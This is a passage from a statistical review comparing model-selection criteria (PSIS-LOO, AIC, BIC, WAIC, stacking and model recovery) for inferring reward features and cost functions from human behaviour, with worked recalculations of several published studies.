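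### When the standard error misleads

Sivula and colleagues checked the paired standard error using theory for linear regression and simulations of several other kinds of model. They identified three situations in which the standard error is unreliable.

The first is when the models make similar predictions, for which Sivula and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4 in elpd. The standard error then tends to be too small, and the error in the estimated difference is skewed. More data do not always help. When one regression adds a single useless feature to another, the skewness of the error tends to −2.83 as the sample grows, which matches the size of the skewness of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The simpler model's expected advantage also stays at about 0.7 standard deviations if the noise variance is right, so even unlimited data would not settle which model predicts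 better. Non-nested models cause less trouble because the skewness shrinks as data accumulate. Like Vehtari and colleagues in their reply to Gronau and Wagenmakers, Sivula and colleagues say that the choice hardly matters for prediction when the models predict similarly, and they lean towards the larger of two nested models.

The second problem is misspecification, especially when there are outliers. These can bias the estimated difference, which a standard error cannot correct. One of their examples uses the reaction times of 18 people who slept three hours a night. A model in which the effect of sleep loss varied between people scored 12.7 higher than a model with a common effect, with a standard error of 9.8. Two outliers had inflated the estimated noise. With a heavier-tailed distribution in place of the normal, the difference grew to 45.4 and its standard error fell to 8.5. A few trips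 on which the driver was lost could distort a softmax reward in a similar way, so the researcher should check the choice model before comparing features.

The third is a small sample of fewer than about 100 observations. Sivula and colleagues advise collecting more data and, as a rough precaution, doubling the standard error. In the example with 40 trajectories, doubling it lowers the probability that A predicts better from 85% to 70%. If the unit is a whole person, they expect the number of people to matter. Most laboratory studies of rewards have far fewer than 100 people.

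In their smallest example, the models predict the energy content of milk in 17 primate species from brain composition, body mass, both or neither. The model with both features scored 4.2 higher than the model with neither, with a standard error of 2.4. Doubling the standard error reduced the probability that it was better from 96% to 81%. Vehtari and Bockting (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, refitted the models with different software and prior settings and got a difference of 3.3, which is just below the threshold of 4 instead of just above it. In their version, each single-feature model scored within 0.4 of the model with neither. The two features are useful only together, so a researcher who screened them one at a time would probably have discarded both.

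Since version 2.10.0, the loo package has reported the probability that each model is worse than the top-ranked model, with a warning if there are fewer than 100 observations or the difference is below 4. The probability can be high even when the difference has no practical importance. In *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, a thread on Stan's user forum, someone reported a probability of 1 for two models with essentially identical predictions. A difference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005 would produce this result.

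### Reporting the best of many feature sets

Seven candidate features already form 127 non-empty sets, and most pairs of these sets are non-nested. Even if each set's PSIS-LOO score is nearly unbiased, the highest score is probably too high, because a set is more likely to come first if chance variation in the data raised its score. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, call the gap between the top-scoring set's estimated and true elpd selection-induced bias.

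Suppose $K$ feature sets predict as well as a baseline, and chance differences from it are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best set will then appear to lead the baseline by about

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-\tfrac12}{K}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Equally good feature sets | Apparent lead of the best, with $\sigma = 3$ |
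|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

With ten sets, chance alone can be expected to produce a lead above 4. The researcher estimates $\sigma$ from the upper half of the observed differences. Feature sets that share features have correlated scores, so the formula may overstate the lead expected from chance when comparing many overlapping subsets.

A biased score can still lead to a good choice of model. McLatchie and Vehtari simulated 100 observations with up to 100 candidate models, only one of which contained the relevant feature. With 100 candidates, the selected model's score was clearly too optimistic unless the feature explained at least about 9% of the variance. Yet choosing the wrong model reduced actual predictive accuracy by a negligible amount in every case. A researcher who only wants good predictions could therefore accept the bias, but it is a problem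 for anyone who publishes the selected model's score or interprets its features.

Forward stepwise selection adds the best-scoring feature at each step, so the selection bias accumulates. One sign of this is that a smaller model appears to beat the full one, and estimated performance then declines as more features enter.

The most thorough remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training set. With ten folds at each level, it takes about 100 fits per feature set, which is impractical if each fit solves a planning problem thousands of times. A bootstrap correction usually takes less computation, and the formula above takes almost none. McLatchie and Vehtari test the formula's assumptions by estimating Pareto k for the differences between models, which requires at least ten candidates. According to its manual page, *loo_compare.Rd*, the loo package automatically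 runs a similar check when comparing more than 11 models, and recommends averaging the models or using projection if the best model's lead could be due to chance.

Projection starts from a reference model with all the features and searches for a smaller set that reproduces its predictions. The choice varies less between datasets because the target is those predictions and not the noisy record. A reference model also helps when there are only two candidates. A reward with time, tolls and scenery contains both, and its posterior shows how large the weights on tolls and scenery might be. McLatchie and Vehtari note that this can be more informative than comparing predictions if the features are not strongly correlated. But if expensive roads are usually scenic, the posterior for each weight may include zero even though at least one of the two features matters.

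### Combining the predictions instead

Stacking, which Vehtari and colleagues suggested in the same reply, avoids choosing a winner. Its weights $w_k$ are non-negative, sum to one and solve

$$\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

Suppose two rewards from earlier studies predict 100 new trips, each a choice between a quick road and a scenic one. The time-based reward gives the quick road a probability of 0.8, and the scenery-based reward gives it 0.2. Drivers take the quick road 55 times.

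| Prediction | Log score | Akaike weight | Stacking weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −84.7 | 99.9999% | 58% |
| Scenery | −98.6 | 0.0001% | 42% |
| Stacked mixture | −68.8 | | |

The time-based reward leads by 13.9, with a standard error of 13.8, yet it receives practically all the Akaike weight. The stacked mixture gives the quick road a probability of 0.55 and predicts much better than either reward. The stacking weights here could mean that some drivers prefer speed and others scenery, or that every driver cares a little about both. They are not probabilities that a reward is correct.

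Akaike weights also depend on how many versions of a model the researcher includes. If a time-based reward and a scenery-based reward have equal scores, each gets half the weight. Adding a near-copy of the time-based reward gives the two time-based models two thirds of the weight between them, although the data have not changed. Stacking is less affected, because a near-copy adds almost nothing to the mixture. Sivula and colleagues cite results in which accounting for uncertainty in the leave-one-out scores improved weights of this kind, but stacking predicted even better.

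### Seven cost functions for human movement

*Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) uses PSIS-LOO to compare seven accounts of the cost, or negative reward, that people try to minimise when they aim at a target. In the table, $s$ is the target and $r$ is the response, such as the distance of a throw.

| Cost function | Formula |
|---|---|
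| Absolute | $\lvert r-s\rvert$ |
| Quadratic | $(r-s)^2$ |
| Inverted Gaussian | $1-\exp\{-(r-s)^2/2\gamma^2\}$ |
| Absolute with effort | $\beta\lvert r-s\rvert+(1-\beta)r^2$ |
| Quadratic with effort | $\beta(r-s)^2+(1-\beta)r^2$ |
| Asymmetric quadratic | $2(1-\alpha)(r-s)^2$ for overshoots, $2\alpha(r-s)^2$ for undershoots |
| Linex | $\frac{2}{\alpha^2}\left(e^{\alpha(r-s)}-\alpha(r-s)-1\right)$ |

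The inverted Gaussian levels off, so it penalizes a huge miss only slightly more than a large one. Linex rises steeply on one side of the target and more gently on the other. Some pairs are nested, since the quadratic cost is the asymmetric cost with $\alpha = 1/2$ and the effort cost with $\beta = 1$. Other pairs, such as the effort and asymmetric costs, are not nested.

In the model, a person sees the target imprecisely and combines what they see with a prior belief about where targets tend to be. They then choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given their own unsteady movements. The researcher infers the belief, the noise and the cost parameter together. For most cost functions the best action has no formula, so each posterior draw would require many numerical optimisations. Straub and colleagues instead trained a neural network to output the best action for any parameter values,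 using the cost itself as the training loss. Training took ten minutes, and 20,000 posterior draws for a typical dataset of 60 trials then took ten seconds.

The team applied the method to data from three earlier experiments, fitting each person separately and presenting one example from each task. In the first experiment, people threw bean bags at targets 3 to 11 feet away. In the second, they held down a button to slide a simulated puck 1 to 5 metres. In the third, they tried to produce forces of 10 to 160 newtons.

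| Task | PSIS-LOO comparison for the example person | Inferred prior belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bean bag | Slight advantage for the asymmetric cost | Close to the average target distance |
| Puck | No decision | Very uncertain |
| Force | Absolute cost with effort best, Linex worst | Differs greatly between cost functions |

The bean-bag result is weak evidence of asymmetry because the best of seven equally good cost functions should appear to lead by about 1.5 standard deviations, according to the formula for selection-induced bias. The force result is clearer. It also matters most for interpretation, because what the researcher concludes about the person's beliefs depends on which cost function the researcher adopts.

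Different costs and beliefs can lead to the same behavior. A person who throws short may expect targets to be close, dislike overshooting or want to save effort. In simulated data, Straub and colleagues could not use the posterior to tell a low prior mean from a high cost of overshooting. Fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

For the quadratic cost with effort, their formula for the best action shows why. If $m$ is what the person perceives and $\mu_0$ is the centre of their prior belief, the action is proportional to

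$$\beta\,\mu_0^{\,w}\,m^{1-w}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the perceptual noise and $\sigma_0$ the spread of the belief. With both at 0.2, $w$ is one half. A person with an effort cost ($\beta = 0.9$) and a belief centred on 1.5 then acts exactly like a person with no effort cost and a belief centred on 1.215. The two explanations have the same likelihood on every trial, so no number of further trials of this kind could separate them.

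Making the target easier to see helps distinguish the two explanations. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.1, $w$ falls to 0.2, so the belief has less influence while the effort cost has the same effect. The person without the effort cost now aims about 6.5% further. Straub and colleagues simulated this approach with 45 trials at each noise level and recovered both the effort cost and the belief with good precision. With 90 trials at a single noise level, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

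## Human data on which the criteria disagree

Some studies of human behaviour score the same fitted models with more than one criterion, and readers can use the published numbers to see why the scores disagree. The Tower of Hanoi study by Gupta and colleagues is especially useful because it fits four accounts of how people use feedback, each with two feature sets.

### Four accounts of feedback in the Tower of Hanoi

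The main task used a puzzle with four disks and three pegs, which has 81 possible states. Participants started with all the disks on one peg and had to reach a random target arrangement within one and a half times the minimum number of moves. Gupta and colleagues recruited 238 people online and excluded 78 with prior experience of the puzzle. In one condition, participants saw a message after each move, "good move +2" if it brought the puzzle closer to the target and "bad move −2" if it took the puzzle further away. Participants with this feedback solved 91.5% of their puzzles, compared with 58% for those without it. Both groups then tried a five-disk puzzle with no feedback and solved 41% and 28%, respectively.

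These success rates show that feedback helps, but not how people use it. The study compares four possibilities, where $k$ is a fitted number:

| Model | Role of the feedback | Parameters with 81 states | Parameters with 8 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 81 | 8 |
| Add-to-value | $k$ times the rating is added to each action's long-run value | 82 | 9 |
| Add-to-reward | $k$ times the rating is added to the immediate reward | 82 | 9 |
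| Ratings-only | The action's value is $k$ times the rating | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the second and fourth models matters for teaching. Someone who fits the ratings-only model follows the hints without learning which positions are good, and may struggle once the hints stop.

The features are the states themselves. One feature set gives each of the 81 states its own reward weight, and the other allows non-zero rewards in only eight states, at the corners of regions in the puzzle's map. The map has three linked triangles of 27 states, and each triangle has three regions of nine states. The target is never in the starting triangle, which leaves six possible target regions. Gupta and colleagues sorted 200 attempts into six groups by target region and cut off each attempt when it first entered that region. They fitted the models by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which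 uses the softmax choice model with soft Bellman values. They added an L1 penalty and chose its strength from six values (including zero) by five-fold cross-validation.

With 81 states, the add-to-value model has the lowest AIC in five of the six groups, while the ratings-only model has the lowest BIC in all six. With eight states, the add-to-value model has the lowest AIC in every group and the lowest BIC in five. In the remaining group, the ratings-only model has a slightly lower BIC, 27.62 per trajectory compared with 27.65, although the paper describes the add-to-value model as the consistent winner on both criteria.

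If a researcher relies on BIC, their conclusion about how people use feedback will therefore depend on the feature set. The add-to-value model has eight more parameters than its one-parameter rival when there are eight states, and 81 more when there are 81. With 81 states, BIC's penalty for the extra parameters outweighs the better fit.

### Rewards on 81 states or on eight

The published tables compare the four models within each feature set. They also contain enough information to compare the feature sets, although the paper does not do this. The calculation below makes that comparison for the add-to-value model.

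The tables give AIC and BIC divided by the number of trajectories. In group 2, which has 34 trajectories, the AIC with 81 states is 22.70 per trajectory, or 771.8 in total. Subtracting the penalty of 164 for 82 parameters leaves a deviance of 607.8. The same calculation for eight states gives a deviance of 799.0. The larger feature set therefore lowers the deviance by about 191 but adds 73 parameters. The AIC penalty for those parameters is 146, so AIC favours 81 states by 45. The BIC penalty is 73 log 34, or 257, so BIC favours eight states by 66.

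| Group | Trajectories | Fall in deviance with 81 states | AIC charge | BIC charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 126 | 146 | 271 |
| 2 | 34 | 191 | 146 | 257 |
| 3 | 27 | 168 | 146 | 241 |
| 4 | 31 | 164 | 146 | 251 |
| 5 | 32 | 150 | 146 | 253 |
| 6 | 35 | 170 | 146 | 260 |

AIC favours 81 states in every group except the first, and BIC favours eight states in all six.

### Testing the recalculation

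The ratings-only model gives a rough measure of how precise these scores are. It contains no state rewards, so it should score the same in both tables, but its AIC differs by up to 0.11 per trajectory, possibly because cross-validation picked different L1 penalties in the two analyses. Differences this small therefore mean little. In group 6 with eight states, the ratings-only model has the better BIC by only 0.03. In group 5, the 81-state feature set has the better AIC by 0.13, which is barely more than 0.11. The other differences between the feature sets are much larger, from 0.48 to 1.33 per trajectory on AIC and from 1.95 to 3.53 on BIC.

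The choice of $n$ affects BIC but cannot reverse the BIC ranking here, because counting moves instead of trajectories increases the penalty. If the attempts in group 2 averaged ten moves, the penalty for 73 weights would rise from 257 to 426.

The parameter count is more of a problem, because the published scores count every weight, including any that the L1 penalty set to zero. In group 2, BIC would favour 81 states if that fit had at most 54 extra non-zero weights. In the other groups the limit is between 34 and 50. The L1 penalty also keeps the fit from maximising the likelihood, so the deviance with 81 states is probably higher than AIC and BIC assume. Both problems bias the scores against the larger feature set, unless cross-validation chose a penalty of zero.

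Some weights are redundant even without a penalty. Each record stops when the puzzle enters the nine-state target region, which it can enter only through three corners. The rewards inside the region can affect the recorded moves only through the values of those corners, so at least six of the nine weights add no freedom to the fit. Removing six from the count lowers the complexity term by 12 in AIC and by about 21 in BIC, which does not change the winner in any group.

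Small samples have the opposite effect, because they make AIC's penalty too light. AICc cannot correct this when each trajectory counts as one observation, because its formula is not valid for 82 parameters and 34 observations. When each move counts as one observation, the result depends on the length of the trajectories. At ten moves per trajectory, AICc adds 53 to the score of the 81-state set in group 2 and less than 1 to that of the eight-state set, so the eight-state set would score better. At 20 moves, it adds only 23 to the score of the 81-state set, which would still score better.

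The published scores therefore do not settle which feature set predicts better. The cross-validation used to choose the L1 penalty already measures how well each model predicts held-out attempts, so comparing those held-out scores between feature sets could help and would avoid counting parameters. To test predictions for new people, each person's attempts would need to stay in the same fold. The held-out scores would also be slightly optimistic, because the same folds were used to choose the penalty.

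The add-to-reward model shows another limit of these comparisons. Even a useless extra parameter should lower the deviance by about 1 on average. Yet in 11 of the 12 comparisons with the baseline (six groups and two feature sets), adding feedback to the reward changed the deviance by no more than rounding error. The L1 penalty may have set $k$ to zero, in which case AIC and BIC penalized the model for a parameter it did not use.

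The add-to-reward model may also have scored poorly because the ratings measure progress towards the target, which, as with drivers' routes, is a shaping term when rewards are not discounted. If discounting is slight, the model predicts nearly the same moves as the baseline for any $k$. Gupta and colleagues conclude that people treat feedback as a sign of long-term success. The model's poor score is only weak evidence for that, because the model might have scored poorly even if people did treat feedback as an immediate reward.

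### Hand paths and joint torques

Even a single criterion can lead to different conclusions about the same movements, depending on which measurement it scores. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016) asked ten people to point at a horizontal surface and touch it wherever they chose. The participants moved at three speeds, with and without a weight on the forearm, and made 900 movements in all.

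The researchers wanted to know what cost people minimise when they reach. They considered three components:

- a kinematic cost, which penalises jerky changes in the joint angles
- an energetic cost, which penalises the work done by the muscles
- a dynamic cost, which penalises rapid changes in muscle torque, the turning force at a joint

A composite cost combines all three. Only the ratios between its weights affect the predicted movement, so it has two more free parameters than the kinematic cost alone. For each person, Vu and colleagues chose the weights that brought the predicted joint angles closest to the recorded ones.

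The kinematic and composite costs predicted the path of the hand about equally well. Their largest fingertip errors averaged 6.2 and 5.5 cm, and the difference was not significant. They differed much more on interaction torque, the turning force that motion at one joint produces at another. An index of how far this force assists the movement averaged between 0.51 and 0.95 across the six conditions. The composite cost predicted the index with an average error of 0.18, compared with 1.49 for the kinematic cost, which often predicted that the force would resist the movement.

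Vu and colleagues then calculated AIC separately for the point where the hand landed and for the interaction-torque index. Their formula is

$$n \log(\text{RSS}/n) + k$$

where RSS is the sum of squared prediction errors and $k$ is the number of free weights plus one for the noise variance. The standard AIC for this kind of model adds $2k$, so the published version charges only half the usual penalty. The size of the published errors suggests that $n$ is 6, one value for each combination of speed and load. That is very few observations for three parameters, so AICc is the more suitable score.

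| Measurement | Score | Kinematic cost | Composite cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing point | As published | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| Landing point | AIC with the full penalty | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| Landing point | AICc with $n = 6$ | 29.0 | 41.6 |
| Interaction torque | As published | 6.7 | −15.2 |
| Interaction torque | AIC with the full penalty | 7.7 | −12.2 |
| Interaction torque | AICc with $n = 6$ | 8.7 | −0.2 |

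For the landing point, the full penalty reverses the ranking of the two costs. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that hand paths showed no obvious need for a composite cost. For interaction torque, the composite cost ranks higher under all three formulas.

The weights were fitted to the joint angles, not to either measurement in the table, so even the standard penalty may be too heavy. A lighter penalty would not overturn the torque result, but it could make the landing-point result a tie again.

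A researcher who recorded only where the hand landed would have little reason to include effort in the feature set. If the researcher also recorded torques, the same people would appear to care about both smoothness and effort. Vu and colleagues ask which measurements should decide between models of movement, and suggest that a good model should explain both the landing positions and the torques.

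### The two-step task and other learning experiments

Studies of how people learn from rewards provide more examples. Most compare learning rules instead of reward features, but they use softmax or similar choice models and the same criteria.

In the two-step task, a person first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to one of two second-stage states but leads to the other 30% of the time. The person then makes another choice, which pays off with a probability that drifts over time. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed four public datasets from this task. They compared two kinds of model:

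- a hybrid reinforcement learning model, which mixes planning with a tendency to repeat actions that paid off
- a family of four active inference models, in which people also value actions for the information they provide

Gijsen and colleagues fitted each person separately and used the number of trials as $n$. They then entered the AIC or BIC scores into a procedure that estimates how common each kind of model is in the population. The estimates for active inference were:

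| Dataset | People | Share using AIC | Share using BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

The criteria agree on the first two datasets, whose participants received especially thorough instructions. On the online data and one condition of the shock experiment, AIC slightly favours the hybrid model and BIC favours active inference. AIC gives a tie in the other shock condition. BIC differs from AIC only in penalising each parameter more heavily, so at least some of the active inference models must have fewer parameters than the hybrid model.

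The population procedure takes an approximation to the log marginal likelihood as input. BIC is meant to approximate this quantity but AIC is not, so the values in the AIC column are harder to interpret as shares of people.

Gijsen and colleagues also simulated choices from the fitted models, which gives some evidence that does not depend on either criterion's penalty. In the online and shock data, people tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a good outcome. The hybrid model reproduced this pattern, but active inference did not. In the other two datasets, active inference came closer to reproducing the strong signs of planning in people's choices. Where the criteria disagree, this check gives some support to the model with the better AIC, although it covers only one feature of the behaviour.

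A similar split appears in a simpler task. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024) compared two learning rules, each with four strategies for exploring, using data from people who chose repeatedly between two options with random payoffs, in 20 blocks of ten trials. One rule was the Kalman filter, an idealised way to update estimates from noisy evidence. The other came from a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions.

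The basal ganglia rule had significantly better AIC scores with all four exploration strategies. On BIC, the rules differed significantly only for the simplest strategy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rule's extra parameters, which allow for differences between people but bring little benefit in such short blocks. With the 200 trials as $n$, the penalty for each of those parameters is 5.3 in BIC and 2 in AIC.

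The result was clearer for how people explore. Under both learning rules, a hybrid strategy had the best BIC. This strategy gives uncertain options a bonus and also makes choices more random when uncertainty is high. The evidence on exploration was therefore strong enough to hold under BIC's heavier penalty, unlike the evidence on learning.

The criteria can also disagree about individuals without changing the overall result. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* compares a Bayesian learning model with one that has extra free parameters for learning rates. The Bayesian model had the lower BIC for 32 of 36 people and the lower AIC for 25. The two criteria therefore selected different models for at least seven people, but both selected the Bayesian model for the majority.

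In other cases the criteria agree. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares models of a two-armed bandit task using BIC and reports fully consistent results with AIC. These examples cannot show how often the criteria disagree, since many papers report only one criterion.

### WAIC and PSIS-LOO on human choices

A limited search found no human study in which the best model by WAIC or PSIS-LOO differed from the best by AIC or BIC among the same candidates. Few studies report a score from each pair. Straub and colleagues, for example, used WAIC for their target-tracking data without reporting AIC or BIC.

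The closest comparison is in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which reports leave-one-out, WAIC and WBIC for four models of decision-making. WBIC approximates the marginal likelihood, as BIC does, so the paper compares predictive criteria (leave-one-out and WAIC) with a criterion of BIC's type. In one model people choose at random, in another they reason about what an action causes, and in a third they treat an action as evidence about the situation. The fourth is a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning.

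| Model | Leave-one-out | WAIC | WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 830.39 | 830.39 | 415.20 |
| Causal reasoning | 729.20 | 729.20 | 366.74 |
| Evidential reasoning | 716.01 | 716.01 | 360.02 |
| Mixture | 712.95 | 712.94 | 359.43 |

Lower is better in every column. The first two columns are on the deviance scale, while WBIC is on the negative log-likelihood scale, so its values are about half as large. All three criteria rank the models in the same order, and the leave-one-out and WAIC values are almost identical.

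The agreement is less impressive at the top of the table, where the mixture leads evidential reasoning by 3.06 on the deviance scale. That is about 1.5 in elpd, well below Vehtari's threshold of 4. The WBIC gap of 0.59 corresponds to odds of only about 1.8 to 1. Evidential reasoning leads causal reasoning by a larger 6.6 in elpd.

When two models score similarly on a criterion, the same criterion can favor a different model on new data. *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health* (2020) shows this with simulated learners. It compares a model that assumes patients and healthy controls come from a single population with one that gives each group its own population distribution. Both models recovered the true learning parameters equally well, but the model with the better WAIC changed between datasets generated in similar ways. In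 human data, the same kind of noise could make WAIC and another criterion favor different models.

WAIC can also favour a model with a parameter that researchers cannot reliably estimate. Xia, Master and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, studied people aged 8 to 30 who learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right choice won 80% of the time. The learning model with the best WAIC included forgetting and separate learning rates for wins and losses. The estimated learning rate for losses was close to zero, and Xia and colleagues could not reliably recover it from data simulated with the model.

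The researchers based their conclusions on the model with the second-best WAIC, which fixes the learning rate for losses at zero. This model reproduced people's behaviour better in simulations than the model with the best WAIC. The choice between them had little effect on the results, because the other parameters led to the same conclusions in both.

Xia and colleagues calculated WAIC from hierarchical models of the whole group, but BIC from separate fits to each person. Any difference between the two rankings could therefore come from how they fitted the models. A fair test would compute BIC and either WAIC or PSIS-LOO for the same choice model, with the same held-out unit in mind.

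### Where the disagreements came from

AIC and BIC disagree on the Tower of Hanoi data because they penalize extra weights by different amounts. In groups 2 to 6, the 73 extra weights raise the log-likelihood by 1.03 to 1.31 per weight. AIC requires a gain of 1 per weight, and BIC requires 1.65 to 1.78. The criteria disagree whenever the gain falls between these two thresholds, so a researcher can report the gain per weight to show readers how close the result is to each one.

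When each person has separate parameters, the difference between the AIC and BIC penalties adds up across people. If a model gives each of 36 people one extra parameter and each person completes 200 trials, the added penalty for the whole group is 72 under AIC and 191 under BIC. If the extra parameters reduced total deviance by an amount between those figures, AIC would favor the larger model and BIC the smaller one.

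The choice of $n$ can matter as much as the choice of criterion. If the eight-state analysis counted moves as $n$, BIC's preference would reverse, as calculated earlier, and BIC would disagree with AIC in all six groups.

An incorrect parameter count affects BIC more than AIC because BIC has a larger penalty per parameter. If only 40 of the 73 extra weights in group 2 were in use, the correct penalties would be 80 for AIC and 141 for BIC. Both are below the 191-point fall in deviance, so both criteria would favour 81 states. The disagreement over feature sets in that group may therefore come from counting weights that the L1 penalty had removed.

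The arm-reaching result has a different cause, since changing the penalty does not reconcile the two measurements. Interaction torque contains a great deal of information about effort, and the landing point contains little. Testing whether effort belongs in the reward requires a measurement that effort would change.

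## Whether the winning feature set is the right one

When two criteria pick different feature sets, a researcher can check which criterion to trust by running both on data simulated from a known feature set. This test is called model recovery.

### Simulating behaviour from each candidate

For reward functions, the test has five steps:

1. Fit every candidate feature set to the real demonstrations.
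2. Solve the soft Bellman equations for each fitted reward and simulate new demonstrations, with the same starting states and the same numbers of people, trajectories and steps as the real data.
3. Fit all the candidates to each simulated dataset, repeating any feature screening or tuning.
4. Score the fits with every criterion and record which candidate wins.
5. Repeat this many times for each candidate and count the wins.

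The result is a confusion matrix, with a row for each candidate that generated data and a column for each candidate selected. In the earlier example of 200 route choices, AIC picked set B (five weights) and BIC picked set A (three weights). If A's features are all in B, we can calculate the matrix from large-sample theory instead of simulating it.

| Generating set | AIC picks A | AIC picks B | BIC picks A | BIC picks B |
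|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 14% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| B | 25% | 75% | 73% | 27% |

If A and B are equally likely to be true, AIC is right 81% of the time and BIC 63%. If A is nine times as likely as B, BIC is right 92% of the time and AIC 85%. The better criterion therefore depends on how often the extra features matter in problems of this kind.

A confusion matrix gives the probability of selecting each feature set when we know which one generated the data. With real data, we know which set was selected and want the probability that each set generated the data. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls the table of these reverse probabilities the inversion matrix, which can be calculated from the confusion matrix with Bayes' rule. With equal prior probabilities, B generated the data in 98% of the cases where BIC picks B, but A generated the data in only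 58% of the cases where BIC picks A.

When the criteria disagree, using both results is better. AIC picks B and BIC picks A in 13% of datasets generated from A and 49% of those generated from B. This disagreement therefore favours B by 3.7 to 1, which gives B a probability of 79% if the two sets were equally likely beforehand, or 29% if A was nine times as likely.

These figures treat B's fitted weights as the truth, but fitted weights tend to exaggerate effects. With a smaller, more realistic effect, AIC would pick B in only 60% of the datasets generated from B, and BIC would pick it in 15%. The odds given this disagreement would still be about 3.5 to 1. Drawing the weights from the posterior would show how much the matrix depends on them.

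The test can take a lot of computation. With 100 simulated datasets per candidate, seven candidates require 4,900 fits, and all 127 subsets of seven features would require 1.6 million. A researcher will usually have to test a shortlist.

### How often the criteria find the generating model

Evans (2019), in *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods*, ran one of the largest recovery tests of choice models in which evidence for each response builds up until it reaches a threshold. Evans simulated 2,500 participants, each with 300 trials in each of two conditions. The conditions could differ in how fast evidence builds up, in the threshold, in both, or in neither.

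All nine selection methods, including AIC, BIC and WAIC, almost always found the generating model when both differences were moderate or large. BIC was nearly perfect when there was no difference, but it often missed small ones. AIC and WAIC found small differences more often but also gave more false positives. AIC did about as well as WAIC throughout and is much easier to compute. Evans used the same baseline parameters for every simulated participant, so the results could change for people who respond very differently.

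Other recovery tests vary in how well AIC and BIC do:

- *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* simulated 352 datasets from eight models, using parameters drawn from the posteriors of 11 real participants. AIC picked the generating model 86.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.
- *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning* used recovery to choose a criterion for a proposed study of walking. With 1,000 simulations per condition, AIC separated its two models better than BIC did.
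- *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* simulated groups of 15 people, and both criteria consistently favoured the generating model. Adding up scores over a group makes this easier than classifying one person.

Most direct comparisons with leave-one-out use models of ratings and test answers. In *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (2022), AIC, WAIC, leave-one-out and Bayes factors each selected the correct model about 26% of the time with 25 rated subjects. With larger samples, Bayes factors reached 70% and AIC 65%, but WAIC and leave-one-out did worse because they more often selected overly complex models. *LOO and WAIC as Model Selection Methods for Polytomous Items* (2018) studied test questions with several answer categories under 32 conditions. WAIC and leave-one-out had a mean power above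 0.93, slightly below that of AIC and BIC. Earlier work on right-or-wrong questions had found the opposite order, so a ranking from one kind of model may not apply to another.

Model recovery can also be poor enough to undermine a result about individuals. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026), people chose between options that paid points in two parts, one shown immediately and the other after their next choice. One model uses the same learning rate for both parts, and the other allows two rates. In simulations, WAIC picked the generating model 53% of the time for one model and 72% for the other. Doubling the number of trials changed these figures to 65% and 71%.

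For the real participants, WAIC favoured two learning rates in 48% of people and a single rate in 52%. These percentages are poor estimates of how many people learn in each way. With recovery rates of 53% and 72%, switching everyone from one model to the other would change the percentage that WAIC assigns to each by only 25 points, so an error of one point in the observed percentage becomes an error of four points in the estimated percentage of people who learn that way.

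The evidence for the group was clearer. Cotet and colleagues also fitted models in which people give the two parts different weights when choosing. Of the four models fitted to 263 people, the simplest, with equal rates and weights, had the best WAIC for 88 people, more than any other model. But its total WAIC was the worst, 615 points behind the best model on the deviance scale, because its margins were smaller where it won than where it lost.

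WAIC also did not reliably show whether patients and healthy controls should share one population distribution in the hierarchical learning models of *Recommendations for Bayesian hierarchical model specifications for case-control studies in mental health*. Both the single-population and separate-population models recovered the learning parameters, but they gave different estimates of the difference between groups. With 50 people per group and 200 trials each, the single-population model underestimated the difference by 29%, while the separate-population model overestimated it by 8%. With 40 trials, the errors were 64% and 28%.

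WAIC did much better in the target-tracking study, where it identified the generating model every time. Recovery rates from one task are therefore a poor guide to recovery in another.

Failed fits can distort a recovery rate. *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics* tested leave-one-out on two models of how people perceive their own heart rate, with 100 simulated datasets per model. It excluded between 8% and 19% of the fits, depending on the combination of models, because the sampler had failed or not converged. If the hardest datasets are the ones that fail, the recovery rate calculated from the rest will be too high, so researchers should report the number of failures alongside the confusion matrix.

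### Two features that coincide on every recorded trip

Model recovery assumes that one of the candidates generated the data. A good result shows that a criterion can distinguish between the candidates, but not that any of them is true.

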